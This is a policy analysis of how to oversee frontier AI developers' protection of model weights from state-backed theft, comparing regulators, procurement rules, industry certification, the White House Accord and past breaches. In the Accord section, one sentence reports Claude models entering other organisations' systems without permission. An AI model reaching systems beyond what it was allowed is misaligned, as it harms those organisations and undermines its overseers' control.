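*Compliance verification* means checking independently that firms comply, because those that certify themselves often fall short. *Enforcement* can mean penalties, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity. Most of the regulators gave firms time to fix problems and punished only serious or repeated failures.

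The report then compares four ways to oversee AI security:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

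The "high" in the first row is a judgement, because nobody has run any of these schemes for AI, and Mitch and colleagues say they could not tell from public data which of the existing regimes produce the best security. They reason that a body with legal power can ask for more because companies can't leave the scheme. The second option has the strictest top tier of the four, since it would require SL5 for models that handle secret government data, but it ranks lower largely because a company can decline the government's business. The ranking is therefore good support for the claim that a law would reach more companies, but weaker support for the claim that it would make each of them safer.

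### How SAFE-AI would work

RAND calls the first option SAFE-AI, a hypothetical scheme detailed enough to show what a regulator would do from day to day.

Congress would pass a law turning CAISI into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute. The president would appoint a five-member board, with the Senate's approval, to make the major policy and enforcement decisions. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations, and a director would run the teams that review plans and inspect companies.

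A developer would begin by registering its model and reporting how much computing went into training it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The board would use the total to place the developer in one of three tiers, for which the report suggests these boundaries:

| Tier | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | Above 10²⁶ FLOPs | Security plan that covers state attackers; regular audits; government penetration tests; continuous reporting |
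| 2, medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOPs | Security plan for the baseline measures; yearly audit |
| 3, low risk | Below 10²³ FLOPs | Registration; baseline measures; self-certification |

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but a company knows how much it will use before training starts. Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when its weights can already be stolen. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which would put it in Tier 2.

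Fixed boundaries go out of date, though. At the pace of progress described earlier, a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in two years will match one that takes 10²⁶ to train today. The new model would fall into Tier 2 despite being just as dangerous. The board could lower the boundary to include it, but Belfield expects thresholds to rise over time so that they affect only a few frontier systems. The board can't do both, so it would have to decide whether to protect only the most advanced models or all the dangerous ones.

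**The security plan.** Developers in the top two tiers would look for weaknesses in their computer systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers, then write a plan for dealing with them. The baseline measures would be prescriptive and correspond roughly to SL3. Tier 1 developers would also have to meet outcome-based standards between SL3 and SL4, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from accessing, copying or tampering with the weights. The regulator would judge whether the plan was adequate.

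SAFE-AI requires less security than the "high" rating might suggest, because it stops short of SL5. A company could comply fully and still have its weights stolen in a top-priority Chinese operation.

**Incident reports.** A company would have to report a serious incident, such as an intrusion or data theft, within 72 hours of discovering it. Whether that is fast enough depends on the company's other defences. In the earlier example of a one-terabyte model, an intruder limited to 1 megabit per second would copy about 3% of the file in 72 hours. At 100 megabits per second, the intruder would copy the whole file within a day. Companies would also submit regular scans for known software flaws and a quarterly report on lesser events, including how quickly they detected and dealt with them.

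Inspectors would work remotely and on site. They would interview security staff, developers and executives, follow the training process from start to finish, and compare what they saw with the plan. A company with repeated incidents would get more visits. Employees could also report violations to the regulator in confidence, with legal protection against retaliation.

**Government penetration tests.** Testers from the NSA or CISA would periodically attack the systems of the riskier developers, and the regulator would receive the results. Government tests can run longer than private ones. According to Mitch and colleagues, private engagements typically last two or three months, whereas CISA's team once spent eight months on a single federal agency. A company required to take the test might try to steer the testers away from its worst problems, because the regulator could punish it for what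 they find. This is less of a problem with the voluntary tests described in the last section, but companies can refuse those.

If a company failed an inspection, the regulator would issue a corrective plan before imposing any fine. The plan would list the faults and set deadlines for fixing them, such as 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones. The regulator would also hold monthly check-ins. A company that fixed everything in time would return to good standing without a penalty.

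The regulator would fine only companies that missed the deadlines. The report suggests fines of $100,000 to $500,000 for faults such as late reports, and up to $10 million for repeatedly failing to put core measures in place. For a critical violation, such as systemic security failure or wilful negligence, the fine would start at $10 million and rise by, for example, $5 million a day. In severe or repeated cases, the regulator could suspend training or deployment until the company fixed the problem. It could also name the company on an annual blacklist.

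### How much the fines would hurt

For a critical violation that lasts *d* days after the deadline, the fine in millions of dollars is

fine = 10 + 5*d*.

After 30 days the fine would total $160 million, about 0.24% of Anthropic's annualized revenue. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November.

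Mitch and colleagues also suggest capping a company's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, with 2% as an example. For Anthropic the cap would be $1.36 billion, which the daily fines would take 270 days to reach. A fine that large starts to affect the company's decision. In the earlier example, a $1 billion security measure left the company $500 million short. If the company were certain to pay the fines, they would cover that shortfall after 98 days. If it thought it had an even chance of escaping them, they would take 198 days. Even at the cap, the company would have to expect at least a 37% chance of paying for the fine to cover the shortfall.

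These figures make the scheme look stronger than it is, because they ignore the corrective plan. Under SAFE-AI, a company could put off the $1 billion measure, wait for an inspector to notice, fix the fault within the deadline and pay no fine. The fines would give it a reason to repair what inspectors find, but little reason to look for faults itself. The regime's success would then depend heavily on how often inspectors came and how good they were. A regulator could change this by fining companies for faults they knew about and concealed, even if they fixed them once caught. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* also calls for consequences for companies that hide known risks.

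Suspension is a far bigger threat than a fine. Anthropic takes in $17 billion a quarter, or about $185 million a day, which is 37 times the suggested daily fine. A halt to all deployment would put most of that revenue at risk. A halt to training would not affect current sales but would let rivals pull ahead, which a company may fear more than any fine of the size RAND suggests.

A regulator might not dare to suspend a model that hospitals and government departments rely on, because doing so would harm them too, and the company would know this. A suspension also doesn't protect the existing weights, which stay on the same poorly defended servers until somebody improves the defences. A ban on training anything more capable seems more useful, because it stops the company from creating a more valuable target for thieves while it fixes its security, and existing customers keep a working service.

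Belfield proposes a related sanction: making access to the latest AI chips depend on following the rules. A company that broke them would keep the chips it has but could not get enough new ones for its next frontier training run. Enforcement would be easier because only one to three companies in the world carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips. But the sanction would work slowly, since a company with a large stock could carry on for some time.

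At least one developer, Anthropic, accepts that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. It told California's governor so in October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. That power is narrower than SAFE-AI's because a judge would have to agree first. It is also aimed at dangerous models, so it might not cover a company whose model was safe to use but easy to steal.

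### What the law already requires

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that deal with the security of frontier models, so the case for a regulator is no longer purely hypothetical.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOPs | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOPs and $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
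| Duty on security | Provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | Publish and follow a plan that covers cybersecurity |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Enforced by | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
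| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to what supporters of a regulator want. It sets a security standard that companies did not write themselves, although the standard, "adequate" protection, is vague. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

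Signatories to the Code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. The list must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code also lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every device that holds them, and checking the backgrounds of staff with access to them. Companies have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights. They don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one already free to download. This exemption handles the problem of ageing thresholds fairly well, because it compares the model with what a thief could get for free.

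The Code's minimum is close to SL3. That minimum does not include states among the attackers every company must plan for, so a company's duty to resist state attacks depends partly on whether it expects them. The NSA said in December that foreign intelligence services are actively targeting American AI companies, so no frontier developer could easily claim that it does not expect such attacks.

California's approach is weaker. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a plan for protecting its unreleased weights, but sets no minimum for what the plan must achieve, so a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less. The company may also redact details to protect its security or trade secrets, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is following the plan. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but the law counts the theft of weights as one only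 if it leads to death or injury. Under that definition, a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model and studied it quietly. A $1 million fine under the law would equal about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

New York's law resembles California's but sets a shorter deadline for reports and creates an office that will specialise in the subject. The office belongs to the department that regulates the state's banks and insurers. That department has experience with cybersecurity rules and with examining reluctant companies.

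None of the three laws appears to have led to a public penalty over weight security by early December 2026. That is weak evidence about how well they work so far, because New York's is not yet in force and the Commission had been able to fine developers of these models for only four months. The EU's maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion, more than RAND's suggested cap, so on paper the Commission can impose a heavy penalty. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model and, in serious cases, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. But most frontier developers keep their weights and security staff in the United States, and the US government might not welcome European officials examining in detail how those companies keep out spies.

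### Slow rules, thin expertise and small firms

Critics of a sector regulator say its rules would be out of date before they took effect. The chemical-plant programme is a good example for them. Its cybersecurity guidance went more than ten years without a review or update, while frontier developers replace their models within months.

Supporters reply that outcome-based rules age more slowly, because "keep state attackers away from the weights" will mean as much in 2030 as it does now. Many basic measures, such as multifactor login and two-person approval for access to weights, will probably also outlast several generations of models. The reply is less convincing on how long the first set of rules would take to write. SAFE-AI's baseline is supposed to draw on AI security standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which Mitch and colleagues qualify with "when developed". Until those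 standards exist, a new regulator would probably have to adapt RAND's incomplete lists.

Lack of expertise is a more serious difficulty. Mitch and colleagues concede that the government may not know enough to write rules for such a fast-moving industry and keep them current. It helps that the regulator would oversee few companies. The office that enforces US health-privacy rules covers more than a million organisations and was at one point down to 60 investigators. The same number spread over the 12 companies that published or updated AI safety frameworks in 2025 would be five for each.

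Finding sixty sufficiently skilled people would be hard, and the regulator would depend on other agencies for its hardest tests. CISA lost red-team staff in early 2025, and the military's testers are understaffed and in heavy demand. Belfield, who favours regulation, also expects companies to need advice from intelligence agencies at SL4 and SL5. So a regulator could probably handle SL3 with its own staff and some hired specialists. Above that level, it would be enforcing standards that only the NSA and a few similar bodies know how to test properly.

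Security rules also burden companies. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees say the rules for defence contractors are a significant barrier to winning government work, and some give up on it. Belfield answers that frontier AI is different, because only a few very rich companies can afford a frontier training run, and they do one or two a year. For them, complying would cost a small fraction of what the model costs. Belfield seems right about the direct cost but leaves out the delays, which could help foreign rivals.

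The answer also works better for Belfield's version of regulation than for RAND's. As drafted, SAFE-AI has no lower limit, so a student who trained a small general-purpose model would have to register it and meet the baseline security measures, which the report suggests setting at around SL3. According to Rosen, OpenAI and Anthropic have not fully reached that level. California avoids this problem by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a federal law could do the same. A revenue threshold alone would miss a small, well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers, so the law would also need to cover any developer above the top compute threshold.

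## Dividing the work, or leaving most of it to industry

The NSA knows how foreign spies work but can't make a private company act on that knowledge, while a new regulator would have the power to give orders but lack the expertise. One option is to divide the work between two bodies, with one supplying the expertise and the other giving the orders, as Britain already does for its phone networks and its biggest banks. The White House has instead left most of the work to the companies, relying on promises, contracts and certificates rather than legal duties.

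### How Britain oversees its phone networks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, advises every sector but regulates none. Huawei's case shows how advice alone can fail. British telecoms operators used a lot of the Chinese company's equipment, so from 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared engineers examined its products. A board chaired by the head of the NCSC oversaw their work. In 2018 the board reported serious faults in how Huawei built its software, and in 2019 it reported no material progress on them. The government's experts had explained the faults publicly, but they could not order anyone to fix them.

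Parliament created binding powers with the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 and gave most of them to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The NCSC remained an adviser.

The NCSC first studied how an attacker could get into a phone network and which defences would do most to stop it. Ministers then turned its advice into regulations and, in December 2022, a detailed code of practice. Some of the rules are plainly about hostile states. For example, operators must ensure that nobody can reach certain network-monitoring tools from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The code is not strictly binding, but an operator that departs from it has to explain why if Ofcom asks.

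Ofcom then checks whether operators comply. It can demand documents, interview staff, enter business premises, and make operators undergo and pay for tests. Operators must also report serious breaches, including any that leave an intruder able to cause serious harm later. A similar rule for AI companies would cover a spy who had entered the network but not yet reached the weights. California's law does not necessarily require companies to report even a completed theft.

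If an operator breaks the rules, Ofcom can order repairs and fine it up to 10% of its turnover. For Anthropic, 10% of annualised revenue would be $6.8 billion. A fine that large would make the $1 billion measure in the earlier example worthwhile for the company if it saw an 8% chance of having to pay the fine. Under RAND's suggested cap, that chance would have to be 37%.

The British system has been slow to take full effect. The Act became law in November 2021, and the code gave the largest operators until March 2024 to adopt the easiest measures and until March 2028 to adopt the hardest. An American law passed in early 2027 on the same timetable would not be fully in force until 2033. Phone companies have decades of old equipment to replace, so AI companies ought to comply faster, though probably not fast enough to protect the models they are training now.

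### An attack on a live bank

Britain's financial regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. It tests the largest banks, insurers and payment systems by simulating cyberattacks on them.

A test begins when the regulators tell a bank that it is due for one. The bank picks a few people to manage the test and keeps it secret from everyone else, including the security staff who will have to respond. It then hires an accredited intelligence firm to study the bank as an enemy would and develop scenarios for who might attack it and how. The scenarios must be plausible and severe, and the regulators can ask the NCSC to comment on them. In 2025 the scenarios most often involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or a malicious insider, and the imagined attackers included highly capable states.

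Accredited testers then carry out the scenarios against the bank's live systems. The people managing the test can halt it if it threatens to disrupt customers. The testers report what they got into and how well the security staff noticed and responded. The bank writes a plan to fix the problems, and its supervisors follow up.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reports that testers succeeded with 469 tactics in 13 tests, or about 36 per test. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as obtaining a password or moving to another machine, so the figure doesn't show how many tests ended with the testers reaching their target. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

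Much of what went wrong was ordinary. Firms had left systems unpatched, allowed weak passwords, and given accounts more access than they needed. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Monitoring also failed to detect data leaving, and development systems were poorly separated from live ones. These last two weaknesses would be especially dangerous at an AI company.

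The same firms had rated their own use of threat intelligence above target in all four areas they assessed. The tests covered much more than threat intelligence, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but a supervisor who had seen only the self-ratings would have been too optimistic.

American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* concludes that basic gaps persist even in the world's most regulated institutions, which seems right. It is harder to tell whether CBEST reduces them, because the published findings don't follow the same bank from one test to the next. A bank may have improved a great deal since its last test, while the gaps reported this year come from another bank tested for the first time.

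A programme of this size could test each of the twelve AI companies with recent safety frameworks every year. Private testers got far by exploiting ordinary weaknesses in banks, so they could probably find many such weaknesses at AI companies that have not fully reached SL3.

| | Phone networks | Banks under CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | NCSC | Private intelligence firms, with comments from the NCSC |
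| Testing | Ofcom can require it | Accredited private testers, hired by the bank |
| Who sees the results | The operator and Ofcom; ministers too if national security is at risk | The bank and its regulators |
| Who can order repairs | Ofcom | The financial regulators |
| Maximum fine | 10% of turnover | No fixed limit |
| What the public learns | General reports and any penalties | A yearly summary without names |

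Even the yearly summary of CBEST results is fairly new. Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023) reports that only the participating firms used to see the results. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) encourages other firms to look for the same weaknesses in their own systems, which they could hardly do while the findings were secret.

### Where the handovers fail

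In a divided system, the people who have the knowledge must pass it to the people who can give orders, and some of it gets lost.

The Bank of England warns that quick fixes to findings often leave the underlying weakness in place, so similar faults return. But its yearly summary adds no new requirements, and the NCSC's contribution to it lets each organisation choose its own controls according to how much risk it will accept. Each bank's supervisor must therefore insist on a proper repair. Outsiders can't tell how often supervisors do this, because the repair plans are private.

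Secret intelligence is even harder to hand over. Suppose the NCSC learned from an intercepted message that a foreign service had a way into one operator's equipment, as Chinese hackers did with American phone companies in the Salt Typhoon intrusions. The NCSC could warn the operator, but if the operator ignored the warning, Ofcom might struggle to fine it, because the operator could appeal and the evidence might reveal how GCHQ had obtained the message.

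In 2023 the NCSC agreed with Britain's data-protection regulator that it would not pass on what a company had told it in confidence without first seeking the company's consent. That promise makes it easier for a company to ask for help early, but it also means the regulator may not hear about a breach from the body that knows most about it.

Supporters of a divided system would keep that promise of confidentiality, because the best argument for dividing the work is that a company can confide in an adviser without risking a fine, while a separate regulator can still punish it. The main objection is that each agency may have only part of the information and assume that the other is dealing with the problem. Requiring companies to report serious breaches directly to the regulator, as phone companies must report to Ofcom, would partly address this. The adviser could then keep early suspicions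 confidential, and the regulator would still learn about serious breaches, provided the company had noticed them.

SAFE-AI, the regulator designed by Mitch and colleagues, would avoid one handover because the testers it borrowed from the NSA or CISA would report directly to it. But companies might start to see the NSA as an inspector and tell it less. An agency that both tested companies for a regulator and advised them in confidence would probably need separate staff for each job, with strict limits on what the two groups could share.

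### Selling to the government

A divided system with real powers would need Congress to pass a law, as would a single regulator. Mitch and colleagues also designed two schemes that could start without a new law.

Under the proposed SecureAI scheme, a developer would need a security authorisation before federal agencies could use its models. The White House budget office would set the policy, and procurement rules would require it in contracts. The office behind FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services, would run the scheme. A developer would hire an accredited assessor, submit a security plan and, if the office approved, receive an authorisation lasting perhaps two years. If the developer later failed to fix a fault, the office could suspend or revoke the authorisation.

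The required level of security would depend on the data that the model handled:

| Authorisation level | Example of government data | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel or financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement or critical infrastructure data | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret data | SL5 |

SecureAI's best feature is that it would cover the systems a company uses to develop its model. Mitch and colleagues point out that a provider can currently offer a model to agencies through an approved cloud service without applying the full set of controls to its own development systems. A thief would then have good reason to target the company's copy of the model instead of the government's.

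But if SL5, the top level, is still out of reach, the government would have to either keep frontier models away from its secrets or waive its own rule. An agency that badly wanted a model would push for the waiver.

Mitch and colleagues expect SecureAI to cover less of the industry than a law would, because a developer can avoid it by not selling to the government or by seeking only a low-level authorisation. They also expect officials to soften the requirements if strict ones threaten to drive suppliers away. The authorisation level depends on how agencies use a model and has little to do with how much harm a thief could do with it. A company's most capable unreleased model might need no authorisation, because no agency has bought it.

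Federal business may not be worth enough to change a large company's decisions. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a fifth of the cost of the $1 billion measure. Anthropic has also risked such business over terms it disliked. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The dispute was not about protecting weights, but a company could also refuse a costly security requirement.

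Supporters can reply that a federal authorisation would influence other buyers. If banks and hospitals began to ask for it too, a company that refused to seek it would lose much more than its government contracts. This is plausible for SL3, which protects against the criminals those customers worry about. Hospitals seem less likely to pay extra to keep a model away from Chinese intelligence.

### A certificate from the industry

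The other scheme would leave the government with almost no role. Leading developers and security experts would form a consortium, which Mitch and colleagues call the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization, and write the standards. Government officials could attend committee meetings but not vote. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to undergo outside audits and accept the consortium's decisions. A public register would show which models had a certificate, and a member that failed to fix its faults could lose the certificate.

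The case for this scheme is that the companies' engineers know which measures would stop an attacker and which would only inconvenience staff. This knowledge matters because the most difficult or expensive control isn't always the most effective. Companies can also update a standard without waiting for a government to finish writing rules, and those that helped write the rules may take them seriously instead of doing the minimum to satisfy an inspector.

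There is some evidence that industry can produce standards. In 2025 the startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits, which it developed with several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives from Fortune 500 firms, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

Enforcing a standard is harder. Mitch and colleagues give this scheme the weakest incentives of the three compliance regimes they designed, and expect its rules to be fairly lenient, because a company that found them too strict could stay out. Fear of losing ground to foreign developers would make staying out more tempting. The consortium could embarrass a member by publishing its failures, but that prospect might stop companies from joining. The people outside the industry who would suffer most from a theft would have no vote on the standards.

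Mitch and colleagues add that the industry-run schemes for the electricity grid and payment cards depend on powers that the government authorised. This is clearly true of the grid. Payment cards look like a partial exception, because the card networks can penalise banks and merchants through their contracts, and few shops can afford to stop taking cards. An AI consortium would have similar power if chip makers and cloud companies refused to serve developers that lacked a certificate. But these companies would be turning away some of their biggest customers, so they would probably need government pressure to do it.

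### What the White House Accord covers

The US government has so far chosen a looser arrangement than either scheme. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

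The promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

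The published commitments do not cover the theft of weights. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers at length. They list cybersecurity, alongside biological and chemical threats, as something to monitor in the models' "capabilities and alignment", and they require the companies to make sure that their models don't hack into systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the same focus in the December statement. An auditor could therefore find that a company had kept every promise in the accord even if a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model.

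Recent events help explain this focus. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. Controls on what a model can reach inside a company may give the weights some incidental protection, for instance against an intruder who tried to use the company's own AI system to find them. But these controls would do little to stop an engineer who had been bribed to steal the weights.

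Each company writes its own minimum standards before the January deadline and could add weight security to them. But companies have little reason to do so under the accord, because no one would penalise them for leaving it out.

Two professional auditors have also questioned the quality of the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of an answer to "Who audits the AI auditors?" a giant loophole. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that could profit from such rules, but the worry is reasonable because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some reason to prefer an undemanding one. Under CBEST, banks also choose and pay their testers, but the testers need accreditation, and regulators ask questions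 if a bank keeps using the same firm.

The accord's main advantage is speed. Six companies are due to have outside auditors three months after signing, whereas Britain's phone companies had more than two years before their first deadline. It is less clear how much the accord adds, since Deutscher reports that the companies had already adopted several of its practices. Supporters can answer that it sets up auditors and board committees that could be useful later. The text acknowledges that governments may turn its measures into law, and Congress could then tell the auditors and committees to examine weight security as well.

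CAISI's testing agreements show that developers will cooperate substantially without being required to. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models, some of them unreleased, and every major American developer had agreed to take part, according to SecureWorld. Developers sometimes handed over versions with weaker safeguards so that CAISI could look for dangerous abilities. But these tests, like the NSA's classified ones, don't check how well the companies guard the models, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing.

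### Assessors who stay

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord requires by letting some outside assessors work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

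OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Resident assessors are well placed to notice a security lapse between audits, such as a traffic cap left too high, but these assessors may not be looking for one. All four groups are known mainly for studying how AI models behave, which is a different skill from keeping foreign spies out of a network. Redactions would also be a bigger problem in a report on weight security, because the company could fairly argue that describing its weak points would help an attacker. Readers of Anthropic's August risk report already face this problem with its six undisclosed caveats.

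The comparison with bank examiners also has limits. A bank examiner has a legal right to see the bank's records and works for an agency that can order changes, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but METR could not make the company fix anything.

Without waiting for Congress, both companies could make these arrangements more useful for protecting weights. They could add security specialists to the teams and let them send unredacted findings to the NSA, which already handles secrets of this kind. The NSA would then know the companies' weaknesses, but it would still have to persuade the companies to fix them.

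## What breach records show about stopping state attackers

Neither central authorities nor sector regulators have reliably kept foreign intelligence services out of the organisations they oversee. These services have also broken into organisations with no dedicated security overseer. The details of the break-ins are still useful, because many depended on basic mistakes.

| Intrusion | State blamed | Main overseer | Time inside | Who noticed first |
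|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, 2014–15 | China | White House budget office, Homeland Security | About 11 months | The agency's own staff |
| SolarWinds in federal networks, 2020 | Russia | White House budget office, CISA | About 9 months | FireEye, a private security firm |
| NSA hacking tools, published 2016–17 | Unproven | The NSA itself | Unknown | Not public |
| US phone companies (Salt Typhoon), 2024 | China | Federal Communications Commission | Probably one to two years | CISA saw the hackers in federal networks |
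| Wolf Creek nuclear plant's business network, 2017 | Russia | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Not public | Not public |
| Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023 | China | None dedicated to security | At least six weeks | The State Department, a customer |

At least three of these intruders stayed well beyond the 93 days needed to copy a one-terabyte model through a traffic cap of 1 megabit per second. The Microsoft intruders stayed for at least six weeks, which would be enough to copy about 45% of the model.

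### Warnings and orders in federal networks

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's personnel files. Federal law required it to run a security programme, the White House budget office set the policy, and the Department of Homeland Security helped agencies detect attacks. In March 2014 the department told OPM that an intruder was in its network. OPM watched the intruder for two months before shutting it out in late May. But a second intruder had got in earlier that month with a contractor's login, and OPM missed it during the clean-up. By the time OPM noticed in April 2015, the hackers had taken the background-check files of 21.5 million people.

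OPM's login security failed. In 2011 the budget office had told agencies to make staff log in with smart cards, which make a stolen password much less useful, but OPM had barely begun to do so. A House committee concluded in 2016 that OPM could have significantly delayed or reduced the theft if it had put such basic controls in place when it first learned of the danger. OPM had both a rule to follow and a specific warning, but nobody had the power to penalise it for being late.

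After the breach, the White House gave agencies 30 days to improve. The share of civilian agencies' users with strong logins rose from 42% to 72% in a few weeks. The speed of that increase shows that the technology agencies needed was already available.

The SolarWinds attack was harder to stop. Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to network-management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company with no security regulator of its own. About 18,000 customers installed the update. Neuberger, who led the White House response, said in 2021 that the attackers then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The government's monitoring system for civilian agencies looked mainly for signs of known attacks, so it missed new code from a trusted supplier.

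CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the affected servers would have neutralised the malware. It had seen victims with that setup, and the attackers got no further there. CISA also said that such a block isn't practical for every organisation. It seems well suited to the servers that hold an AI company's unreleased weights, since they have little need for outside connections.

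After FireEye, itself a victim, raised the alarm, CISA quickly ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the software immediately, but it could not give the same order to the private victims. An executive order in May 2021 then required agencies to use multifactor login and keep better logs. So a central authority with binding powers can speed up the response to an attack, even one it failed to detect.

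### The NSA loses its own tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The theft suggests that expertise alone is not enough to protect weights. The agency ran its own network, employed some of the world's best attackers and defenders, and was under no pressure to launch products. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so the thieves may have had them for three years.

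Outsiders still don't know which safeguard failed. One theory is that an employee took the tools, and another is that an NSA operator carelessly left them on a computer used in an attack. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of some NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published any. That group may have captured the tools when the NSA used them against Chinese targets.

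North Korean hackers used one of the stolen tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. Russian military intelligence used the same tool a month later in NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. Microsoft had fixed the software flaw behind the tool a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but no such fix would stop a stolen model from running.

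The NSA's loss lends some support to the experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But a single loss doesn't show that the NSA is bad at preventing theft, because there is no public record of the thefts it has prevented.

### Regulators with few rules

American phone companies had a sector regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), but it had written few binding rules about securing their networks. By the end of 2024, the White House had counted nine phone and internet companies breached by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. The hackers collected call records, listened to some conversations, and reached systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

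Several ordinary safeguards had failed. Companies had left known flaws unpatched and kept too few logs to establish what the hackers had done. According to Neuberger, one administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers. CISA's staff had already seen the same hackers in federal networks, though they did not know how large the campaign was. That earlier detection helped investigators trace the hackers.

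The FCC responded in January 2025 by ruling that a 1994 wiretapping law already obliged phone companies to secure their networks. It also proposed requiring them to certify each year that they had a security plan. Ten months later, under new leadership, it voted 2–1 to withdraw the ruling. The majority called the ruling unlawful and ineffective and pointed to the companies' voluntary promises, including faster patching and fewer unnecessary outgoing connections.

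Salt Typhoon is a poor test of strong regulation because the FCC was not acting as a strong regulator. Neuberger said British officials had told her that the breach would have been found and contained faster under their telecoms rules, which is a weaker claim than saying the rules would have prevented it. Those officials had an interest in praising their own system, and the NCSC later reported related activity in Britain.

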